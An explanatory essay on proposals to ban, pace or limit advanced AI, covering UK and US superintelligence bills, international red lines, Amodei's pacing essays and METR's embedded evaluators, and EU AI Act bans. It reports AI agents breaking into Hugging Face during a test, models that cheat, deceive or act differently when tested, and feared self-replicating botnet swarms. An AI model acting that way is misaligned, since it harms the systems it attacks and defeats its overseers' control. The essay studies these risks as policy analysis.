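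In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September. He told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Its published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The draft would make designated suppliers of AI compute record their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies on its own. Automating AI research would itself be a crime, with the same maximum sentence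 as building a superintelligence, life in prison. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government declined, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it is considering narrower measures. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law without government support.

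### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Critics say that legislators cannot ban what they cannot define, and the campaigners' wording supports this objection. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* describes superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier legislative proposal, refers to systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape oversight and upset international stability. The two descriptions could cover very different systems. Adaptive malware that disabled police computers might meet the definition in Sobel's bill even if it could not hold a conversation.

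The American definition changed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. That definition could therefore have covered a product already on sale. The later bill requires a system to outperform people in most domains or tasks, but a court would still need a list of tasks and a way to count them.

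A definition based on the power to overthrow a government is also flawed because no laboratory could safely test whether a system has that power. A law that applied only after a system had demonstrated it would come too late.

Supporters can reply that the law doesn't have to identify the exact point of danger. Nuclear regulators class uranium as highly enriched at 20%, although a bomb doesn't suddenly become possible at that level. A compute cap works the same way. It will stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, but companies and inspectors can tell which side of the line a project is on. The objection is strong against a ban that relies on the word "superintelligence" but much weaker against a cap.

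### Whether the ban would outlaw today's systems

Banning a list of precursor traits is another way to act before the final danger, but such a list can cover too much. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the American bill lists six traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, and hacking is also on the list. By their own account, the bill would outlaw existing frontier models. The ban on deception might cover even more systems, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie.

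Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. Some supporters would say more bluntly that if today's systems already have these traits, that is a reason to stop them. This position is consistent, but it means defending a ban on present AI, which will persuade fewer people than a ban on a hypothetical superintelligence.

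Schlangen's objection holds for the bill as written, but better drafting could answer much of it. The British draft mostly restricts *improvements* in dangerous skills, and counts a skill only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Under such a law, a company could keep an existing model in service but could not train one that is better at hacking.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The bill would leave most uses of AI alone, but recursive self-improvement would again be difficult to define, because engineers already use models to write much of the code for new ones. Schlangen notes that the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The British draft forbids research in which an AI system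 shapes the goals or methods, unless a person has approved them before each important stage. A company might comply by having someone approve them without reviewing them.

### If the risk is 1% and not 50%

Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain, but a ban can be justified at lower odds. A rough calculation shows how much the odds matter. Suppose superintelligence would kill all 8 billion people if it went wrong. If it went well, it would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Suppose also that researchers could use the delay to halve the risk.

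Halving a 50% risk would save 2 billion lives on average, enough to justify a delay of more than 300 years. Halving a 1% risk would save 40 million, which justifies a delay of less than seven years, or only 16 months if superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths. A ban is therefore worthwhile at a 50% risk on almost any estimate of the benefits. If the risk is 1%, the ban has to be short and researchers have to make good use of it, so the Statement's open-ended prohibition would be hard to defend on these grounds alone.

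A ban could still be justified at a 1% risk of extinction, because the calculation leaves out future generations and consent. Future generations would lose everything in an extinction but comparatively little from a delay of a few decades. People may also reasonably refuse to let a company take a 1% chance of killing them, whatever the average benefit.

The need for enforcement counts against a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should destroy a rogue data centre by force if diplomacy fails, which could start a war. That danger may be worth accepting if the risk from AI is 50%. But if the risk is 1%, a policy that halved it but added half a percentage point to the chance of an equally deadly war would have no net benefit.

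Nobody has measured the probability, but uncertainty about it does not justify using the lowest estimate. Someone who thinks 1% and 50% are equally likely to be right should use the average, 25.5%, which in this calculation would still justify a delay of about 170 years.

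## The case for red lines and a slower pace

Many people who fear uncontrollable AI still don't want a ban, either because they put the risk well below 50% or because they think research can reduce it. They would let development continue under two kinds of rules. Red lines would forbid a short list of things, and pacing would tie the speed of other development to how well developers can show that their systems are safe. Proposals for red lines come mostly from scientists and former officials. Proposals for pacing come largely from people inside the AI companies, which is one reason others distrust the idea.

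### What a red line forbids

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people expressly agree to it and take part;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
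- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The line on deception protects the tests for all the others, because a good test result means little if the system can fake it. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that a system will not cross a line. This applies the strong precautionary principle to five dangers rather than to a whole technology. The scientists also wanted governments to register large training runs, and wanted AI developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

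Regulators would still face hard decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The damage was minimal, but the red line on cyberattacks concerns what a system can do, so a regulator would have had to judge whether the agents could have caused serious losses. Regulators would also have to judge what counts as "unduly" or "substantially".

The idea reached diplomats in September 2025, when two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask governments to agree on international red lines.

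The organisers give examples of two kinds of red line. Lines on use would prohibit people from handing nuclear launch decisions to AI or deploying systems that pose as human. Lines on behaviour would prohibit systems that replicate without permission and systems that operators cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. The organisers don't endorse any particular line, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. That probably helped them collect signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on where the lines should go.

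The *Global Call* insists on "clear and verifiable" lines, but its organisers leave the testing methods to a future international body. This body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and would check systems from any company or country. It could check some of the suggested lines much more easily than others. An inspector can order a shutdown and see whether it works, or put a system in an isolated network and watch whether it copies itself, although a model may behave differently if it detects the test. A line on the use of AI in nuclear command would be harder to check, because few governments would let an inspector see how their command works. The organisers also suggest a line on persuasion beyond the level of human experts, but the result of any test of this would depend on the audience and the topic.

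The signatories asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached one. Under the organisers' own, more modest plan, states would by the end of the year either start work on a General Assembly resolution or issue a ministerial statement opening treaty negotiations. The organisers have held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six areas of risk came up every time, among them loss of control, offensive hacking and mass manipulation. They take this as a sign of convergence, but it is a weak one, because people can agree that hacking is a problem without agreeing on what level of hacking ability is too much.

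The prohibitions are absolute because a company under competitive pressure can nearly always find a benefit that seems to outweigh a small risk. The drawback is that they also apply when the benefit really would outweigh the risk, so the list has to stay short. Red lines also don't slow development that doesn't cross them. Under the IDAIS wording, AI systems could do nearly all the work of building their successors, at any speed, as long as people approved and helped.

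### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence request for the US to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The signers include Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, as well as Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. The request had 1,324 signers by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

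The signers wanted governments to prepare the means of coordinating a slowdown later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The argument for preparing now is one of option value. Nobody can slow the whole industry at short notice without a way to verify that every company is complying, and building one in advance costs little even if nobody ever uses it.

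The signers also say they turned to a government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment added to the letter that the laboratories should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

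The letter does not define "pace." *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, takes it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The forecasters think it may be good to begin with domestic American rules, even though the letter asks for an international effort.

### From transparency to a slower pace

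Amodei has made the most detailed case for pacing, in three essays that grow more demanding. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why he had until then asked only for transparency. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Now that the risks were visible, he wanted frontier models regulated like aircraft. Independent testers would examine each large model for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block or reverse its release.

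In September Amodei argued that testing was not enough and that AI capabilities had to advance more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Then companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

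Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, but today's models act as agents and sometimes cheat or deceive, so researchers have real failures to study.

Amodei's argument meets the condition that a slowdown is only worthwhile if people learn something from it. But it doesn't by itself favour slowing down now. The models of 2028 will presumably teach researchers even more than those of 2026, so someone could use the same argument to postpone the slowdown until then. To justify slowing down now, Amodei has to show that there is a period when models are capable enough to study but not yet capable enough to do irreparable damage, and that this period is ending.

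His evidence is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow as AI becomes more powerful. The incident shows that such misalignment occurs, but his forecast of more capable agents is an extrapolation.

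On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The table compares them with what Anthropic has done voluntarily. The details come from Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, and from Anthropic's own announcements.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | Publishes risk reports |
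| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block release or internal training | Works with outside evaluators, who cannot block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Hosts a team from the nonprofit METR |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve the next | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment of more capable models without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

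The duties would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay also helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

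### How a speed limit would work

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is hard to forbid because ordinary engineering already includes some of it. Amodei thinks no company should attempt the extreme form, "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. His proposed waiting period doesn't require defining where ordinary engineering becomes full RSI. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's version lasts 14 days, during which staff can still use the model for safety and security work.

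Research would not stop during the wait, because the company would carry on with its previous model. Suppose the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of W days, the company completes work that would have taken W/r days with the new model, so it loses

W × (1 − 1/r) days.

If the new model speeds up research by a quarter, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days and a 14-day wait delays it by about three. If the new model doubles the speed, the 60-day wait delays research by 30 days. The rule therefore restrains small improvements very little and large jumps more, as its designers want. But the delay for each generation of models can never exceed the length of the wait, however large the jump.

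Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to calculate the total delay. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because the older model is only slightly behind, which doesn't depend on the forecast, though the exact figures do. If Gould and Bostock are roughly right, Amodei's speed limit would provide about four months of the extra year or two he hoped for, and the rest would have to come from longer waits or from the fifth principle.

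The speed limit also restricts when a company may use a new model, but not how much more capable that model may be than the last one. A company could respond by training fewer models with bigger jumps in capability between them. Only the rule that safety must keep up with capability would prevent this, and it is the least specific of the five.

### Inspectors inside the companies

An outsider could not tell from a company's products whether it had kept to a waiting period. Amodei admits that publishing more wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes copying banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. An evaluator with employee-like access could look up who is using a new model and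 for what. Deciding what counts as capability research would be harder, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depends significantly on the redacted material.

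The first test of these terms came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

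In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. The public statement was not false, but it was more reassuring than the evidence justified, and only someone with inside access could have noticed.

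In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Writing before the terms were public, Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Financial auditors with such ties might have to step aside. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a release or an internal training run. Amodei's legislation would partly address these concerns by giving licensed testers the legal power to do so.

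### Promises to pause

Companies had promised conditional pauses long before these essays. Under a safety framework, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to particular safeguards, or to stopping, if a model reaches them. Supporters preferred this to a general moratorium, and one early defence was titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. (RSP stands for responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its framework.) One reader replied that a company working on something that might kill everyone should offer "multiple 9's of confidence" (99.9% or better), and that nobody could. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies reduced them.

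Little remains of these promises. OpenAI's framework still says that, for models with a critical level of hacking ability, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate. After the Hugging Face incident, several outside experts thought that the model involved might have crossed the threshold. Nolan reported that by the end of July OpenAI had deactivated the model but had not confirmed whether it had crossed the threshold. Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause training.

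Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral version of that commitment, arguing that stopping while rivals continued would not make anyone safer. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also describes the November measures as experiments, so the company can end them when it likes.

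Financial incentives conflict with all these promises. Anthropic's stock market debut came less than two weeks before the November essay, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The June essay appeared at about the time the company filed a draft for that listing and released a new model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If every company slowed down equally, the leading companies would keep their lead, and Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

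This justifies examining the details of Amodei's proposals, but not dismissing them. He says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay matters, and a company that holds back its new models loses sales. He is also asking for testers who could shut down Anthropic's own training runs. Commercial pressure is most visible in the size of the voluntary steps. The Straits Times links the choice of 14 days, rather than the minimum of 60 that Amodei recommends, to investors' demands for new models.

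### Slower, but to the same place

People who want a ban think this is all beside the point. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he should stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the figure to 85. He calculates that six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would add only 84 days before people lost control, even if research stopped during every wait. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

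Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes the race worse by taking part. Amodei believes that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, for example because job candidates who turn down rival firms tell them why. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but says that Anthropic also pushes its rivals towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

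Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. The first claim is an argument against stopping alone and has less force against a ban that covers everyone. The main disagreement is over the second. Amodei's fifth principle could work like a ban, because if nobody could show that safety had kept up, nobody could train the next model. But developers would have to prove their case one model at a time. That is enough if each model's failures are a good guide to the next model's, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe they may not be, because methods that work on every weaker system can fail on the first one strong enough to win.

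### Arbitrary numbers and untested forecasts

Sceptics doubt that there is a reason to slow down. Parekh recounts that Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected the September plan and that Washington called it a hoax. One complaint is that the numbers are arbitrary. Amodei does not explain how he chose 60 to 90 days, and "significantly greater capabilities" could mean almost anything until someone specifies how to measure it. He also said in his June essay that laws written in 2023 would have aimed at the wrong targets, so sceptics can ask how he knows that laws written in 2026 would not.

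A rule can be useful without an exact number if the regulator can change it, as with the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. They found that, of the policies with the same worst-case protection, only this cap is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later. Their proof supports the adjustable form of Amodei's speed limit, but it doesn't give a starting number. It also applies to a technology whose scale a regulator can measure, and there is no agreed measure of frontier models' capabilities.

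The forecasts are a weaker part of the case for pacing. The organisers of the *Global Call* cite experts who predicted in 2024 that AI might be able to replicate and spread across the internet by itself as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. Amodei's prediction about a swarm is also for 2027, so nobody can yet say that either was right. A year without such an incident would not refute Amodei, because he is predicting only what a swarm could do. Testers could check his prediction more directly by measuring how far groups of agents spread through isolated copies of real networks, and the results would give the regulator a better basis than a date for setting the waiting period.

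## Ethical limits on what AI may do to people

Supporters of ethical limits think that some uses of AI are wrong no matter how well people control the system, so they would keep these limits even if researchers solved alignment. For example, an employer might use a perfectly obedient system to rate how enthusiastic a warehouse worker's face looks. Slowing AI development would give engineers time to stop systems from acting against their operators' wishes, but it would not help her. Supporters' four arguments concern dignity, consent, accountability and future generations.

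### Treating people as objects

The dignity argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea to data in 1969. It upheld a sample census but warned that a state would be treating people as things if it forcibly catalogued their whole personality, even anonymously. Social scoring comes close to this, because it rates people on their conduct in one part of life and others use the rating to decide how to treat them elsewhere. Manipulation also violates dignity, because it bypasses a person's judgement. A gambling app does this when it works out that a customer is too tired to resist and sends its offer then. A system that poses as human, an example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, does something similar.

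A Kantian would object to AI systems that score or manipulate people, even if the scores were accurate or the manipulation made people healthier. But banks already score borrowers, and advertisers already play on people's feelings, so defenders of this argument have to distinguish acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. They usually object to using scores from one part of a person's life in another, and to influence that works only if the target doesn't notice it.

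Supporters of early limits want rules soon because people get used to being watched. Workers who have spent ten years performing for a camera that rates their moods may tell a survey that they don't mind it, and legislators would then see no demand for a ban. Some steps are also hard to undo. The Dutch data protection authority said that by 2024 the American company Clearview AI had collected more than 30 billion photos of faces from the internet without asking the people in them.

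### Imposing risks without consent

Doctors may not test a drug on people who haven't agreed to it, even if the trial would probably save lives. Many supporters of limits think AI companies should likewise need the public's consent before exposing it to grave risks. One difficulty with this argument is that almost everyone imposes some risk on strangers without their permission, as drivers do on pedestrians.

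The legal scholar George Fletcher distinguished mutual risks from one-sided ones in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Drivers impose similar risks on one another, whereas someone who keeps a dangerous animal imposes a risk that the neighbours do not impose in return. Fletcher thought the victims of one-sided risks should get compensation. A company that took a 1% chance of killing everyone would be imposing an extremely one-sided risk. If the disaster happened, nobody would be left to compensate, so the company would need people's permission first.

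Requiring individual consent from eight billion people would give each of them a veto. A more practical version would let elected legislatures decide, though the US Congress cannot consent on behalf of Kenyans. Consent also means little once people have no alternative. For example, a patient can refuse an AI diagnosis only while some clinic still employs a doctor who can diagnose them.

The consent argument can conflict with the dignity argument. If a worker agrees to let her employer score her emotions, the practice may be acceptable under the consent argument but still wrong under the dignity argument. The EU's AI Act follows the dignity argument. *Chapter II*, a page in an independent guide to the law, explains that consent does not make a prohibited practice lawful.

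### Having someone who must answer

When an AI system refuses someone a job, a benefit or parole, supporters of the accountability argument want a named person to be able to explain the decision, correct it and take the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn make this difficult. The programmer cannot foresee the decision and the operator cannot control it, so blaming either seems unfair.

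Critics reply that a company chose to use the machine, and courts can hold it liable as they would for a defective product. That is a good answer for a victim who wants money, but someone refused parole wants reasons and needs to reach a person who can change the result.

Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme shows what can happen when no person reviews automated decisions. The government's computers spread people's annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with their fortnightly reports as a sign of overpayment. The government pursued more than 400,000 people for debts, many of which did not exist, and largely left them to prove the calculation wrong. It did not concede that the method was unlawful until 2019, about three years after automating the scheme. Officials could have checked Robodebt's simple arithmetic by hand, but they could not check a neural network that way.

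The rule has to come early because an agency that replaces its caseworkers also loses the people who could review the machine's decisions. This argument is also central to the case against weapons that choose whom to kill.

### Obligations to people not yet born

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that traditional ethics was unprepared for modern technology because it dealt mainly with neighbours and near-term effects. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He based this duty on an obligation to ensure that humanity continues. Supporters often describe it instead as a claim that future people have on the living, but Jonas thought that people who don't exist cannot have rights. His model for the duty was a parent's care for a newborn, who can offer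 nothing in return.

Jonas's duty does not depend on any particular person being worse off, so it avoids a puzzle that other theories face. A major decision about AI would change who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so people living in 2150 could hardly complain that a different decision would have been better *for them*.

Jonas also said that when a technology might destroy humanity or what makes life human, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than the good one. In his view, they may risk everything to avert a catastrophe, but never merely to make life better. This is a strong precautionary principle for the most extreme cases, and Sunstein's objection that inaction has dangers too applies to it. Jonas's reason for acting early is more widely useful. Like Collingridge, he thought that people find a technology much harder to refuse once they depend on it, and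 future people would inherit that dependence without having had any say.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act turns parts of the dignity argument into law. Its first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. An amendment in July 2026 added bans on systems that make two kinds of sexual material.

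| Practice | What Article 5 forbids | Main limits on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Distorting people's decisions through hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, poverty or similar situation | Same test of harm |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by behaviour or character, then treating them worse | Applies if the treatment is disproportionate or the data come from an unrelated context |
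| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Police may use AI to support a human assessment of facts linked to a crime |
| Face scraping | Building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images online or from CCTV | Does not cover targeted searches for particular people |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Exempts medical and safety uses |
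| Sensitive sorting | Inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | Exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition | Police identifying people remotely in public places, in real time | Police may, with authorisation, seek certain victims, suspects in serious crimes, or people behind an imminent threat |
| "Nudification" | Generating sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent | Covers general-purpose systems only if they lack reasonable safeguards |
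| Child abuse material | Generating child sexual abuse material | Same rule on safeguards |

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Regulators have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but there is hardly any public enforcement to show how they will interpret the bans.

Several of these red lines are not absolute prohibitions. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, separates the absolute bans from the relative ones, which have exceptions, and describes the Act's whole article on prohibited practices as limited in scope. The ban on live face recognition is relative because it balances privacy against finding a kidnapped child, so it is not a red line in the strict sense.

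The sexual-image bans show the harm that can occur when a rule comes late. An app that digitally undressed women appeared in 2019, but the original AI Act did not ban such apps. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of large numbers of real people. Spain then proposed a ban, and Belgium supported the aim because it wanted to protect people before harm occurs, according to comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026). Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, defended it on grounds of dignity. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, he said the apps had "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women.

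According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban covers systems built to make such images, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Legislators acted quickly after the Grok scandal, within a year, but this was seven years after the first app. A ban written in 2019, however, might have covered only single-purpose apps and missed general chatbots.

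The same amendment postponed many of the rules that matter most for accountability. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this duty will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for many systems. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi concludes that the amendment weakens the Act overall.

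### An example: emotion recognition at work

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids a call centre from using software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The rules differ because an employee who needs the wage has less power to refuse than a customer, who can hang up. The ban also protects job applicants.

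The other official reason is that the science is weak. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that equates scowling with anger would therefore miss most angry employees and label some calm ones as angry.

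The dignity argument implies that the ban on emotion detection at work should remain even if the software becomes reliable, since a perfect detector would leave workers unable to keep their feelings about their boss private. If unreliability were the only problem, the ban should end once the software improves.

The exemption for medical and safety uses is narrow. An employer may not scan staff for burnout or depression on health grounds, because the European Commission does not count general wellbeing monitoring as a medical use. A camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep is lawful under Article 5 without the exemption, because the law treats tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion.

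The definition covers only biometric data, meaning data about the body or physical behaviour. Article 5 therefore bars an employer from inferring an employee's frustration from the rhythm of her typing, but not from the words in her emails. Data protection and employment law may still prohibit the latter. It is hard to see why her dignity should depend on whether the software analyses her typing rhythm or her words.

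### Pope Leo XIV and Microsoft

Pope Leo XIV has made human dignity the centre of the Catholic Church's teaching on AI. On 25 May 2026, he released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. He had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), Leo XIII's letter defending workers during industrialisation. Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because AI raises similar questions about dignity, justice and labour. In a January 2026 message, he also warned that chatbots which simulate empathy and friendship intrude on human relationships.

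*Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 Vatican document, argues that a person's worth comes from being created in God's image, not from skills or achievements, and that people who use AI to make decisions remain responsible for those decisions. Someone who doesn't share the religious premise can still see its advantage, because if human worth depended on intelligence, it would be in doubt as soon as machines became more intelligent than people. A secular defense of dignity needs some other basis that doesn't depend on people outperforming machines.

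Microsoft started from a similar principle, that people matter more than AI, but set a different kind of limit. On 14 September 2026, it opened a six-week consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft for the models it builds itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the draft's red lines, which neither customers nor users can override. They include helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, making malicious deepfakes and evading human oversight.

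In Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct, the code's rules come first, followed by the policies of the business using the model and then the user's preferences. The code requires models to accept correction and shutdown, keep their actions visible to auditors, and stop at an agreed point until someone renews their authorisation. Any agents they delegate work to must follow rules at least as strict. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that a model must fail a task if it can finish it only by meaningfully violating the code. This matters because an agent that puts success first has a reason to work around any safeguard that would prevent it from succeeding.

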